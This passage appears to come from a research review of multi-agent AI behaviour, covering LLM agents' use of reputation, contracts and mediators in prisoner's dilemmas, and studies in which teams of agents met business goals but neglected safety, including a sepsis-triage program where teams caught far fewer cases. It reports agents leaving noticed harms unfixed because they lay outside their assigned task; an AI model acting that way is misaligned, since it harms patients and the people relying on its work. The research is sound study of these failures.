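Changing partners cut the gain from repeated play by about half, even though agents could read a new partner's past actions. Also showing them the actions of that partner's earlier partners did not help. Models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Cooperation was a rational choice under every arrangement except the single game, so the models seemed to have trouble using reputation.

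A contract can make cooperation the better choice by changing the payoffs. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

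A mediator is a program that players can allow to move for them. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who delegates cannot end up as the only cooperator. In the experiment, the models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them.

Selection favoured cooperative strategies here because the arrangement made cooperating more rewarding, whereas in Willis and colleagues' large groups it favoured selfish ones because defecting was more rewarding. These remedies address incentives directly, but nobody has shown that they work in larger groups. If a contract needs everyone's consent and each player independently accepts with probability 95%, it passes in 86% of groups of three but only 4% of groups of 64. Large groups might therefore need contracts that bind only those who sign.

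### Nine agents and nobody responsible

Cooperation can also break down in a team whose members all have the same goal. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 tasks, teams of agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but worse at respecting ethical or safety concerns. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by comparing one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

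One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals. The table shows how the share of cases caught changed when a team replaced a single agent.

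| Model | Change in cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but the pattern was not general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. Catching fewer cases also saved money, so the teams were making a different trade-off, not simply doing worse work.

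Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. An agent that works on one part of the program may never test the whole, so it does not discover that patients are being missed. Or it may notice the harm but leave it alone because fixing it is outside its assigned task. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and developers train models to follow instructions closely, but this habit can be a weakness when agents work in a team.

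Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, even in their worst runs.

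Weaker incentives cannot explain this gap, since the team had no conflicting interests. The cause seems to be a mix of poor coordination and the agents' tendency to stay within their own tasks. The effect of the number of agents is less clear, because the manager also split the work into eight parts. To measure it, researchers could give the same eight parts to teams of two, four and eight programmers.
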